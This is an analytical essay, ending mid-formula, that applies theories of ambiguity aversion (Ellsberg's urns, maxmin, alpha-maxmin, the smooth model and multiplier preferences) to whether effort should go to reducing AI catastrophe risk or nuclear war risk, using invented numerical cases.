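# Ambiguity Aversion and the Ranking of AI Risk against Nuclear War

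## What is ambiguity aversion, and why might it change how AI risk ranks against nuclear war?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference, other things equal, for options whose probabilities are better known. Decision theorists distinguish *risk*, where the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, from *ambiguity*, where she is unsure of them. A spin of a roulette wheel involves risk, while the possibility that a new technology will cause an unprecedented disaster involves ambiguity. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati 2024) traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "uncertainty" for what later writers called ambiguity.

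Ambiguity aversion matters to anyone who has to divide a limited budget between very large dangers. Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, range from near zero to near certainty. Many people think estimates for nuclear war are better grounded, since they can draw on some eighty years of history with nuclear weapons. Because nobody knows the odds for AI, a funder who dislikes ambiguity might move it either down or up her list.

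### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist who was also advising the US government on nuclear deterrence in those years. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people deliberately depart from the accepted theory of rational choice. In the example, two urns each hold 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix, which could be anything from no red balls to 100. Someone names a winning colour, you pick an urn and draw a ball at random, and you receive $100 if the ball has that colour and nothing otherwise.

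People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they do care which urn they bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned chose the 50/50 urn both when red was the winning colour and when black was. A small minority preferred the unknown urn both times.

No single probability fits the majority's two choices. Let *r* be the chooser's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, and suppose she always takes the bet she thinks is more likely to pay out. If she prefers the 50/50 urn for red, *r* must be below 0.5. If she also prefers it for black, 1 − *r* must be below 0.5, so *r* must be above 0.5. Crooked Timber's *Daniel Ellsberg has died* (2023) gives this argument in nearly the same words. The minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

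These choices violate the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain postulates behaves as though she assigned a probability to every event and chose whatever did best on average by those probabilities. Hill (2018) points out in *Decision under Uncertainty* that a follower of Savage must therefore condemn the majority's choices as irrational. Some people find that verdict drastic. Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after reconsidering them in light of the postulates.

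The preference is more than a way of breaking ties. According to Ellsberg, many people still bet on red from the known urn when only 49 in 100 of its balls were red, so they accepted a slightly lower chance of winning in order to know the odds. Seeing a sample of four balls from the unknown urn, two of each colour, reduced their reluctance to bet on it only somewhat.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally. Later experimenters found the same preferences in many of their subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions experiments in which the pattern was rarer than the literature usually assumes. The preference can also reverse when the chance of winning is low. Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

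Ellsberg thought the majority were responding to the quality of the information about likelihood, meaning its amount, reliability and consistency, rather than to the size of the prize or the relative likelihood of the colours. He listed several signs of high ambiguity: information is scanty, plainly unreliable or conflicting, people express little confidence in their estimates, and different people's expectations differ widely. By that last sign, at least, AI catastrophe is extremely ambiguous.

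### Credal sets and expected value

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a state of the world *s* has probability *p*(*s*) and the option yields *v*(*s*) in that state, the expected value is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*s*) over all states. A bet that pays $100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $50.

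That calculation needs one probability for each state. A person facing ambiguity may have no single number she is prepared to stand by, so many theorists instead describe her beliefs with a *credal set*, the set of probability assignments she treats as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and who together represent her state of opinion. Each option then has a range of expected values, one for each probability assignment in the set.

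If the credal set for the unknown urn contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, a range Hill uses, then a bet that pays $100 on red has an expected value between $30 and $70, and so does the same bet on black. With the known urn, a bet on either colour is worth $50. Someone who gives extra weight to the low end of each range will prefer the known urn for both colours. These preferences are consistent because the lowest probability of red (0.3) gives the highest probability of black (0.7), so she gives extra weight to a different probability of red when she evaluates each bet.

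In Ellsberg's account, ambiguity-averse people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, but they don't actually expect the worst. He called this conservatism and distinguished it from pessimism.

Ellsberg's prizes were $100 or nothing, so in his example the ambiguous event is a gain. A catastrophe is a loss, and the change of sign matters a good deal. Keep the same urn and the same credal set, but let a red ball now *cost* the chooser $100. Her expected loss runs from $30 to $70, and the worst member of the committee is the one who puts red at 0.7. If she went entirely by the worst expected value, which is what the maxmin rule requires, she would act as though red had a 30% chance when red pays and a 70% chance when red costs. She shuns the unknown urn either way. But the probability on which she acts lies below her middle estimate in one case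 and above it in the other. (Whether people do in fact treat ambiguous losses like this is a separate matter, which choices between $100 and nothing cannot settle.)

### The ranking question and two answers to it

In this report, ranking AI risk against nuclear risk means deciding which of the two the next unit of effort from a fixed budget should go toward reducing. A unit might be a million dollars or a year of a good researcher's time. The bigger risk doesn't always rank higher, because effort spent on a risk that nobody can reduce achieves less than effort spent on a smaller one that can be reduced.

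Two lines of thought start from ambiguity. On the first, the *discounting view*, figures for AI catastrophe should count for less in the ranking because they rest on argument rather than frequencies.

1. A unit of effort against a catastrophe is a bet. It pays only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened and the work prevents it.
2. The odds of the bet on AI are less well known than the odds of the bet on nuclear war, because the AI figures come from argument and the nuclear figures have some history behind them.
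3. Other things equal, one should prefer the bet whose odds are better known.
4. So the AI figures should count for less, and where the two bets otherwise look about equally good, the next unit should go to nuclear risk.

The *precautionary view* is that a poorly known probability of catastrophe is a reason to give the risk more priority.

1. Everyone is already exposed to both catastrophes, whether or not anybody works on them.
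2. Where the probability of a disaster is poorly known, one should give extra weight to the higher probabilities that the evidence leaves open.
3. The evidence leaves much higher probabilities open for AI than for nuclear war.
4. So AI risk should count for more than a best estimate of it would suggest, and where effort goes about as far against either danger, the next unit should go to AI.

Both arguments rely on ambiguity aversion, but they differ on what it should be applied to. In the first, the payoff of the work is ambiguous, and because that payoff is a gain, a cautious person values it less. In the second, the disaster itself is ambiguous, so a cautious person treats it as more probable.

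In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider an argument close to the discounting view, but they compare work on extinction risk with distributing bednets against malaria, whose near-term benefits researchers can estimate within fairly tight bounds. They argue that an ambiguity-averse funder would not think worse of the extinction work. The level of extinction risk is already extremely ambiguous, with published estimates from around 1% to 50%, and they see no reason to think that work on the problem makes the ambiguity worse. (Separately, they hold that ambiguity aversion is irrational.) Their reply removes an objection to the work but, unlike the precautionary view, does not treat the ambiguity as a reason in its favour. The difference in ambiguity is also smaller when the alternative is work on nuclear war instead of bednets, because there is no series of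 past nuclear wars from which to estimate a frequency.

Ellsberg's work gives some support to both views. He observed that a rule giving extra weight to the worst reasonable expectation will favour familiar courses of action with "known risks" over new ventures, perhaps even when the familiar course is dangerous. This fits the discounting view. He added that confidence in the familiar may be self-deceptive and depend on overlooking some treacherous possibility, a warning that may apply to the belief that nuclear risk is the well-understood one. But the same rule also has people act as though the worst outcome were more likely than they think it is, and when that outcome is a catastrophe, this is the precautionary view's second premise.

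The discounting view also rests on a confusion between ambiguity and low probability. An ambiguous estimate could be too low as well as too high. If the evidence is too thin to support a figure of 10%, it may also be too thin to rule out 30%. Someone who finds the arguments for AI catastrophe *bad* should lower her estimate, and she needs no aversion to ambiguity to do that. Ellsberg was explicit that all evidence bearing on likelihood already belongs in the estimate, and that ambiguity concerns how far the finished estimate can be relied on. The numbered argument ranks AI lower because its first premise treats the work as a bet on a gain. Without that premise, the weakness of the evidence favours neither cause.

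The precautionary view has a different gap. Its first three premises concern how likely the disasters are, but the ranking also depends on what a unit of effort achieves, which is why the conclusion has to assume that effort goes equally far against both risks. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, a high probability of catastrophe would be alarming but would be a poor reason to spend the next million dollars on AI risk. The third premise also depends on which estimates one accepts. Someone who rejected the highest estimates for AI as unreasonable would have much less reason for caution.

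### An invented case

The numerical example below shows what each decision rule implies. The numbers are invented and should not be read as estimates. I chose them to be simple and to make the problem clear.

In a simple example, the probability of AI catastrophe over some fixed period lies between 0.1% and 90%, and a sceptic who has to give a single estimate says 0.5%. The probability of nuclear catastrophe lies between 0.5% and 2%, with a single estimate of 1%. The two catastrophes are independent. The world is worth 100 if neither happens and 0 otherwise, which treats the catastrophes as equally bad and total. One unit of effort removes 1% of whichever risk it is spent on. This is a *proportional cut*, meaning that it removes the same share of a risk whatever the risk's size.

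Someone who uses the single estimates can calculate the ranking directly. Without extra effort to reduce either risk, the expected value of the world is 100 × 0.995 × 0.99, or 98.505.

| The unit goes to | Risk before | Risk after | Expected value of the world | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5% | 0.495% | 98.50995 | 0.00495 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.99% | 98.51495 | 0.00995 |

Nuclear risk ranks first, by about two to one, because its single estimate is twice as large and the same proportional cut removes twice as much risk.

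In general, if *a* is the probability of AI catastrophe and *n* is the probability of nuclear catastrophe, then with these numbers a unit spent on AI raises the expected value of the world by *a*(1 − *n*), and a unit spent on nuclear risk raises it by *n*(1 − *a*). The first is larger exactly when *a* is larger than *n*, so an expected-value maximiser here funds work against whichever catastrophe she thinks more likely.

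The ranking depends heavily on the cut being proportional, because one unit then removes more from a larger risk. It removes a thousandth of a percentage point from an AI risk of 0.1% and nine tenths of a point from one of 90%. With nuclear risk held at 1%, the ranking ranges from about ten to one in favour of nuclear at the bottom of the AI range to 891 to one in favour of AI at the top. The two-to-one result for nuclear therefore depends on acting on the sceptic's 0.5%. An ambiguity-averse chooser may accept 0.5% as the best single estimate and still give weight to the rest of the range, nearly all of which lies above 1%.

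## How does the maxmin rule rank the two risks?

Someone who follows the maxmin rule values each option at its lowest expected value across the credal set, and picks the option with the highest such value. In the invented case, the rule ranks AI first by 441 to one, although the sceptic's single estimates rank nuclear war first by two to one. The size of the margin depends on several assumptions, but which risk ranks first depends mostly on whether the chooser's highest probability for AI catastrophe exceeds their highest probability for nuclear catastrophe.

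### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule

The standard form of the rule comes from two theorists at Tel Aviv University. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from Ellsberg's urns. They suggest that a person who knows too little about the second urn to settle on one probability treats several as possible, and that her aversion to uncertainty leads her to judge each bet by the lowest expected value that any of them gives it. If *C* is the credal set, the value of an option *f* is

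*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over every *p* in *C*, of the sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*f*, *s*) over all states *s*,

where *v*(*f*, *s*) is the value of what *f* yields in state *s*. With only one probability assignment in *C*, this is ordinary expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as though she used this formula with some credal set. In the 1989 journal version, they list six axioms, most of which are familiar from older theories. For example, the chooser must be able to rank all the options consistently, and she must not prefer an option that is worse in every state. The axiom that expresses ambiguity aversion concerns mixtures, which are lotteries with known odds, such as a coin toss, that decide which of two options she gets. If she is indifferent between two options, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either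 one.

The unknown urn shows why someone might want a mixture. With the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.7 for red, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst. She can hedge by letting a fair coin decide which bet she holds. She then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 under every assignment in the set.

An expected-value maximiser also obeys this axiom, but only because she is indifferent between the mixture and its parts. Her indifference follows from the standard independence axiom, which requires two equally good options to remain equally good when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. If the bets on red and black are equally good and each is mixed half and half with the bet on black, the first mixture is the hedge and the second is just the bet on black, so the hedge is worth no more than the bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler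 therefore require independence only where the third option gives the same result in every state, because such an option cannot hedge anything.

Their theorem derives the credal set from a person's preferences. The set need not contain every published estimate, and a cautious person could obey all the axioms with quite a narrow set. They also mention a second reading, on which *C* contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On that reading, their axioms support a criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where the experimenter has no prior probabilities. Neither reading determines which figures for AI catastrophe belong in the set, and the results below depend heavily on that choice.

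### The worst case for every option

The following derivation uses the invented numbers, so it is only an illustration. The probability of AI catastrophe, *a*, can be as high as 90%, and the probability of nuclear catastrophe, *n*, can be as high as 2%. The expected value of the world is 100(1 − *a*)(1 − *n*).

All three expected values in the table fall as *a* or *n* rises, so the worst assignment for every option is 90% for AI and 2% for nuclear war.

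| Option | Expected value of the world | Lowest expected value | Gain over no extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 100(1 − *a*)(1 − *n*) | 9.800 | |
| One unit to AI | 100(1 − 0.99*a*)(1 − *n*) | 10.682 | 0.882 |
| One unit to nuclear war | 100(1 − *a*)(1 − 0.99*n*) | 9.802 | 0.002 |

The maxmin rule selects AI, where the gain is 441 times as large. The chooser makes the same choice as an expected-value maximiser who is sure that the probabilities are 90% and 2%, so these are called her *effective probabilities*. She may still think 0.5% is the best single estimate for AI, but that estimate does not affect her choice.

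For any pair of probabilities, the ratio of the two gains equals the ratio of the *odds* of the two catastrophes, where the odds are the probability that a catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it does not. This follows from dividing both gains, *a*(1 − *n*) for AI and *n*(1 − *a*) for nuclear war, by (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*), which leaves the odds *a*/(1 − *a*) and *n*/(1 − *n*). At the worst assignment, the odds are 9 for AI and 1/49 for nuclear war, so the gain for AI is 441 times the gain for nuclear war. At the sceptic's single estimates, the odds are about 0.005 and 0.010, so the gain for nuclear war is about twice the gain for AI.

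Odds rise with probability, so with equal proportional cuts the rule ranks AI first whenever the top of the AI range is above the top of the nuclear range. The AI range does not have to reach 90%. Under this rule, a sceptic whose best estimate for AI is 0.5%, but who cannot rule out 3%, should still fund AI work, which comes out ahead by about three to two. Evidence that lowered her best estimate but not the top of her range would not change this result. Many people will find that hard to accept, and theorists have proposed softer rules that give some weight to the rest of the range.

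The maxmin rule ranks spending the whole budget on AI above splitting it, even though the rule rests on a liking for hedges. Half a unit on each risk gives a lowest expected value of about 10.242, roughly halfway between the two pure options and well below the 10.682 from spending everything on AI. The bets on red and black made a good hedge because each did badly where the other did well. Work on AI and work on nuclear war both leave the world at its worst under the same assignment, so combining them gives no protection against that assignment.

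### Why the minimum applies to whole options

The minimum in the formula is over probability assignments, and each assignment covers both catastrophes. The worst probabilities for the two risks can therefore be combined only if a single assignment in the credal set contains both. In the committee that represents the credal set, this means one member must hold both opinions.

Suppose the committee has only two members. One puts AI at 90% and nuclear war at 0.5%, and the other puts AI at 0.1% and nuclear war at 2%. Neither member combines 90% for AI with 2% for nuclear war. The first member expects the world to be worth 9.95 and the second expects about 97.9, so the maxmin rule uses the first member's figures, including her low figure for nuclear war. AI now leads by 1,791 to one.

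The link between the two opinions can even reverse the ranking when the tops of the ranges are close. If one member says 3% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, and the other says 1.9% and 2%, the AI range has the higher top. But the second member is more pessimistic overall, and she thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI catastrophe, so the rule narrowly favours nuclear work.

In the invented case, any probability for AI can go with any probability for nuclear war. Gilboa and Schmeidler define the product of two credal sets similarly. They pair every member of one set with every member of the other, treat the two matters as independent within each pair, and then add all mixtures of the resulting joint distributions. The mixtures don't change the minimum, because the expected value under a mixture is an average of the expected values under its parts and so cannot be lower than the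 lowest of them.

When the range for AI risk runs as high as 90%, though, letting opinions on the two risks vary independently affects only the margin. Any member who puts AI risk at 90% expects the world to be worth less than 10 without extra work. Any member who thinks nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe must put both risks at 2% or less, and so expects the world to be worth at least 96. The most pessimistic member is therefore always more worried about AI.

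### Competing catastrophes

The figure of 441 is the product of two factors, 45 and 9.8. At the worst assignment, AI catastrophe is 45 times as likely as nuclear catastrophe, so a 1% cut removes 45 times as much probability. The factor of 9.8 arises because preventing one catastrophe saves the world only if the other doesn't happen. There is a 98% chance of no nuclear catastrophe and a 10% chance of no AI catastrophe, so preventing an AI catastrophe is 9.8 times as likely to save the world.

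A high probability of AI catastrophe thus makes nuclear work less valuable, even if nobody has learned anything about nuclear war, because surviving one catastrophe matters less if another is likely to follow. With nuclear risk at 2%, a unit of nuclear work adds 0.0199 to the expected value of the world if AI risk is 0.5%, and 0.002 if AI risk is 90%.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies this effect when the probabilities are known. Someone divides a budget among several independent threats to human survival, and money raises the chance of surviving each threat in proportion to the amount spent. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances, so, other things equal, more of the money should go to the threat that humanity is less likely to survive. In the paper's example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes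 are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives 3.2%.

Most people do not seem to find this obvious. In Elga and colleagues' first experiment, 783 American participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three such threats, knowing the probability of each disaster and how far the money would reduce it. They correctly gave more to threats that money could reduce more easily, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the threats with the lowest chances of survival. This is some reason not to rely on intuition about how much a high AI risk should affect nuclear work, though it does not show that the AI risk is high.

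Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, get the opposite result for disasters that leave survivors. In their model, a catastrophe destroys part of what people consume. The threat of a second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because people who expect to be poorer value what they have left more. In one example, each catastrophe would halve future consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a lone catastrophe, but 40% to avert the same catastrophe when a second one also threatens. The result holds only if people are sufficiently averse to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1).

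The two results are compatible. Averting one catastrophe is pointless if the other happens and leaves nothing of value, but if both would leave a damaged world with people in it, a second loss may hurt more than the first. In the invented case both catastrophes are total, so the first effect applies and counts against nuclear work. A large share of the nuclear war scenarios people worry about would leave survivors, and for those the factor of 9.8 is probably too large and the correct ranking might even be the reverse.

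### If effort removes a fixed amount of risk

The factor of 45 assumes that each unit cuts a risk by a fixed proportion. If a unit instead removes a fixed amount of probability, say 0.01 percentage points, from either risk, the gain at the worst assignment is 0.0098 for AI and 0.001 for nuclear war. AI still ranks first, but by a factor of 9.8, because only the effect of competing catastrophes remains.

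In the table, the top of the nuclear range stays at 2% while the top of the AI range varies. Each entry is the gain from AI work divided by the gain from nuclear work under the maxmin rule, so a figure above 1 means the rule ranks AI work higher.

| Highest AI probability admitted | Each unit removes 1% of the risk | Each unit removes a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 |
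| 10% | 5.4 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 49 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 441 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 4,851 | 98 |

The ranking changes at 2% in both columns, so the direction of the result is the same, but the preference for AI work is much weaker under a fixed cut. Someone who admits AI probabilities of up to 50% should then value AI work less than twice as much as nuclear work, and she should prefer nuclear work if it removed twice as many percentage points per unit. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga makes the same point with smaller risks. If the chances of surviving two threats are 90% and 99%, a small fixed improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the second. He agrees that the difference is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each threat.

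Which kind of cut is the better model depends on the work. A safety measure that every developer adopted might prevent a roughly constant share of accidents, which would fit the proportional cut. Work that closes off one route to disaster removes that route's probability, which may be the same whether or not the other routes are likely. The maxmin rule does not determine which description fits a funder's project, but the answer may change the margin by a factor of 45.

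### Stakes, links and known effects

The derivation also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If a nuclear catastrophe would leave the world with half its value and an AI catastrophe would leave it with none, the lead for AI at the worst assignment rises from 441:1 to 891:1, because there is less to gain from preventing the nuclear catastrophe. If the AI catastrophe is the one that leaves half, the lead falls to about 40:1. AI still ranks first in both cases, but stakes this unequal would change the ranking if the tops of the two ranges were closer together.

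Another assumption is that the catastrophes are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely. This could be false, for example if AI systems might set off a nuclear war. Suppose that such wars made up a tenth of the 90%, and that work on nuclear weapons removed 1% of that tenth as well as 1% of the ordinary nuclear risk. A unit of nuclear work would then be worth about 0.09 at the worst assignment instead of 0.002, which is 45 times as much but still only about a tenth of the value of a unit of AI work.

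Finally, the result assumes that every member of the committee agrees about what a unit of effort achieves, which may be its least realistic assumption. A member who thinks AI catastrophe 90% likely may think so because the problem is extremely hard, and she might then expect the next unit of effort to achieve very little. If she thought that a unit of AI work removed less than about 0.0023% of the AI risk, while a unit of nuclear work still removed 1% of the nuclear risk, her figures would favour nuclear work. The 441-to-one result therefore holds only for a chooser who faces ambiguity about how likely the catastrophes are but not about how much the work reduces the risk.

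### Certain doom and the worst outcome

As the top of the AI range approaches 100%, the maxmin rule increasingly favours AI work. At 99.9%, with the proportional cut, the ratio is nearly 49,000 to one. At exactly 100%, the result depends on whether work can still reduce the risk. If a unit of work would still remove 1% of the risk, the probability would fall to 99%, and the world would be worth 0.98 with AI work and 0 with nuclear work. But people who call a catastrophe certain usually mean that nothing can prevent it. If the credal set contains even one probability assignment of that kind, the lowest expected value of every option is 0.

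The rule then ranks AI work, nuclear work, doing nothing, and even making nuclear war more likely as equally good. One could add a tie-breaker that favors an option if it does at least as well under every assignment and better under some. Work on either risk would then rank above doing nothing. The tie between AI work and nuclear work would remain, because each does better than the other under some of the remaining assignments. So anyone who wants to use the maxmin rule has to exclude the claim that doom is certain and unavoidable, and nothing in the rule justifies excluding it.

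A well-known objection to worst-case reasoning about extinction looks similar but concerns a different rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised it when he introduced the idea of existential risk, which covers threats to humanity's survival or to its long-term potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, discusses *maximin*, the principle that one should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can remove existential risk entirely, since some freak physical event could always destroy the Earth. The worst outcome of every action therefore includes extinction, and maximin tells people to do whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom concludes that it would have us all "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He repeats the remark in Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he calls the implication implausible.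 (He adds that economists who follow John Rawls use the same word for a principle about the worst-off groups in society, which the objection may not affect.)

Bostrom's maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, however unlikely, whereas the maxmin rule ranks them by their worst expected value, which depends on probabilities. The two rules coincide only if the credal set contains every possible probability assignment, because it then includes one that makes the worst outcome certain.

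Suppose the chooser in the invented case could instead spend her unit of effort on a party, which is worth 0.5 whether or not a catastrophe follows. If she compares worst outcomes, the party gets 0.5 and work on either risk gets 0, so she chooses the party. If she compares lowest expected values, with AI risk capped at 90%, the party gets 10.3 and AI work gets 10.682, so she chooses AI work. But if she also allows that AI catastrophe may be certain whatever anyone does, the lowest expected values are 0.5 and 0, and Bostrom's objection applies to the maxmin rule as well.

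## Do less extreme rules give the same ranking?

Most rules less extreme than maxmin still rank AI work first in the invented case, but its lead is smaller and depends more on how seriously the chooser takes the high estimates. The multiplier rule, which comes from macroeconomics, can leave the sceptic's two-to-one preference for nuclear work unchanged. All the calculations below still assume that a unit of effort removes 1% of whichever risk receives it, and that nobody disputes this figure.

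Under any one pair of probabilities, the gain from a unit of AI work is *a*(1 − *n*) and the gain from a unit of nuclear work is *n*(1 − *a*). The first minus the second is *a* − *n*. So a rule that averages over several pairs, using the same weights for both programmes, ranks AI first exactly when its average for *a* is higher than its average for *n*.

### Alpha-maxmin

The alpha-maxmin rule looks at both ends of an option's range of expected values:

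*V*(*f*) = α × (lowest expected value of *f*) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value of *f*).

With α at 1 this is the maxmin rule, and with α at 0 the chooser goes entirely by the best case. (Some authors attach alpha to the highest value, so it is worth checking which way round a given paper has it.)

The rule resembles an older one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, in which alpha measures pessimism. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci derived the newer rule from axioms in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002). They keep most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms but replace the one that requires a liking for hedges with one that requires indifference between options with the same range of expected values. Anyone who satisfies these axioms behaves as though she used the formula, with a single alpha for every choice.

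In the invented case, each option has its lowest value at the pair 90% and 2%, and its highest at the pair 0.1% and 0.5%.

| Alpha | Gain from AI work | Gain from nuclear work | AI gain divided by nuclear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.0020 | 441 |
| 0.5 | 0.441 | 0.0035 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.0047 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.2 |

AI work ranks higher once alpha passes about 0.0045. People usually call someone with an alpha below 0.5 ambiguity seeking, because she gives more weight to the best case than to the worst. Ghirardato and colleagues mention experiments in which subjects were attracted to ambiguity. But even an ambiguity seeker with an alpha of 0.1 prefers AI work here by 19 to one.

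This is odd if the rule is supposed to measure aversion. It happens because the range of 0.1% to 90% is very lopsided around the sceptic's best estimate of 0.5%. Someone with an alpha of 0.5 gives both ends equal weight, and so acts on an AI probability of about 45%. That is ninety times the best estimate, which an expected-value maximiser would use.

The width of the range matters more than the chooser's attitude to ambiguity. For AI to rank first, the top of its range must exceed 2% if alpha is 1, 2.4% if alpha is 0.5, and 5.6% if alpha is 0.1, so a large change in attitude moves the threshold by only a few percentage points. Lowering the top of the AI range from 90% to 3% cuts AI's lead at an alpha of 0.5 from 126:1 to about 1.2:1.

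The rule also ignores every estimate between the lowest and the highest. If 999 members of a committee put AI risk below 1% and one puts it at 90%, the rule gives the same answer as if half of them had said 90%. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, regard this as close to pathological when the set is meant to contain every probability assignment the person choosing thinks possible. In their example, four assignments give one option expected values of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and another option 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. The second option is more sensitive to which assignment is right, so an ambiguity-averse person ought to like it less, but alpha-maxmin ranks the two equally for every alpha.

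### The smooth model

Klibanoff and colleagues propose a rule that uses the whole set. The chooser gives each probability assignment a weight for how plausible she finds it. She works out the option's expected value under each one, passes that value through a function φ, and averages the results:

*V*(*f*) = the sum, over all assignments *i*, of *m*ᵢ × φ(*U*ᵢ(*f*)),

where *m*ᵢ is the weight on assignment *i* and *U*ᵢ(*f*) is the expected value of *f* under it. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value using the average probabilities. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected value rises, an improvement counts for more under the assignments where things look bad, and the chooser is ambiguity averse.

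The weights describe what she believes, and the curve describes how much she dislikes not knowing. The maxmin rule represents both with the credal set alone, so a wide set may reflect ignorance, caution or both. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the weights to a manager's opinion of the experts she consults. The manager might guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that guess less than a 20% chance in a lottery and so want to be more careful about it.

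Suppose the chooser considers two theories about AI. She gives a weight of 0.8 to the first, under which the risk is 0.2%, and 0.2 to the second, under which it is 50%. Her average is 10.2%. For simplicity, assume she is certain that the nuclear risk is 1%. The value of the world now runs from 0 to 1, and φ(*U*) = −exp(−4*U*), where 4 is her degree of ambiguity aversion. With an exponential φ, improving every outcome by the same amount never changes her choices, a property that Klibanoff and colleagues call constant ambiguity aversion.

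A small improvement is weighted by the slope of φ at the point where it occurs. The effective probability follows from this in four steps.

1. The expected value of the world is 0.99 × 0.998, or about 0.988, on the low-risk theory, and 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, on the high-risk theory.
2. The slope of φ is 4 × exp(−4*U*), which is 0.077 on the low-risk theory and 0.552 on the high-risk theory. An improvement therefore counts about seven times as much if the high-risk theory is true.
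3. Multiplying each slope by the weight on its theory gives 0.0615 and 0.1105. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.36 and 0.64.
4. The average risk under these new weights is 0.36 × 0.2% + 0.64 × 50%, or about 32%.

This 32% is her effective probability when she ranks small units of effort. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use the same calculation to study how much people spend on protecting themselves. They call the result a distorted probability and write it as the average of *p* × φ′(*U*) divided by the average of φ′(*U*), where φ′ is the slope of φ. The distorted probability is higher than the plain average of *p* because theories with a larger probability of disaster also have a lower expected value, where the slope is steeper.

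One way to judge whether 4 is large is to consider two equally plausible theories, one on which humanity certainly survives and one on which it certainly does not. The table's second column gives the *known* chance of survival that a person would accept in place of that situation. The other columns give the effective probability of AI catastrophe when the 50% theory has a weight of 0.2, as above, and when its weight is only 0.01.

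| Degree of aversion | Known chance of survival accepted instead | Effective AI risk, weight 0.2 | Effective AI risk, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 14.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 28% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 17% | 32.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 7% | 48.6% | 29.2% |

A degree of 4 is strong ambiguity aversion. Someone with it would accept a drop in their chance of survival from one half to one sixth to know the odds.

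When the high-risk theory has a weight of 0.2, ambiguity aversion does not decide which programme comes first. AI work leads by 11 to one on the plain average, and a degree of 4 widens that to about 47 to one. (If each unit removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the lead only goes from 1.1 to one to about 1.5 to one.)

With a weight of 0.01, ambiguity aversion does decide the ranking. The average AI risk is 0.7%, below the nuclear 1%, so someone without ambiguity aversion funds nuclear work. A degree of aversion just under 1 is enough to put AI work first. If the weight falls to 0.001, nuclear work stays first until the degree reaches about 5.7. Under alpha-maxmin these three people would all choose alike, since they share the same two theories, whereas the smooth model also takes into account how plausible each person finds the high estimates.

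As aversion grows, the effective probability approaches 50% for any two nonzero weights. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that the smooth model approaches the maxmin rule as aversion rises, if the assignments stay the same.

The extra sensitivity requires the chooser to supply the weights. A person who cannot say whether AI risk is 0.2% or 50% may find it no easier to say how plausible each figure is. The result also depends on how she divides the possibilities into theories. Suppose she splits the high-risk theory into two, with risks of 10% and 90%, and gives each a weight of 0.1. Her average is still 10.2%, but at a degree of 4 her effective probability rises from 32% to 71%, because the model treats uncertainty within a theory as ordinary risk and uncertainty between theories as ambiguity. For AI risk, which has no agreed list of theories, it is hard to know which uncertainty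 should count as which.

### Multiplier preferences

The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the multiplier rule in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001). It suits someone who has a best guess but does not fully trust it. She starts from one reference model *q*, considers every other probability assignment as well, and penalises each one according to how far it is from *q*:

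*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over every *p*, of [the expected value of *f* under *p*, plus θ × *R*(*p*, *q*)].

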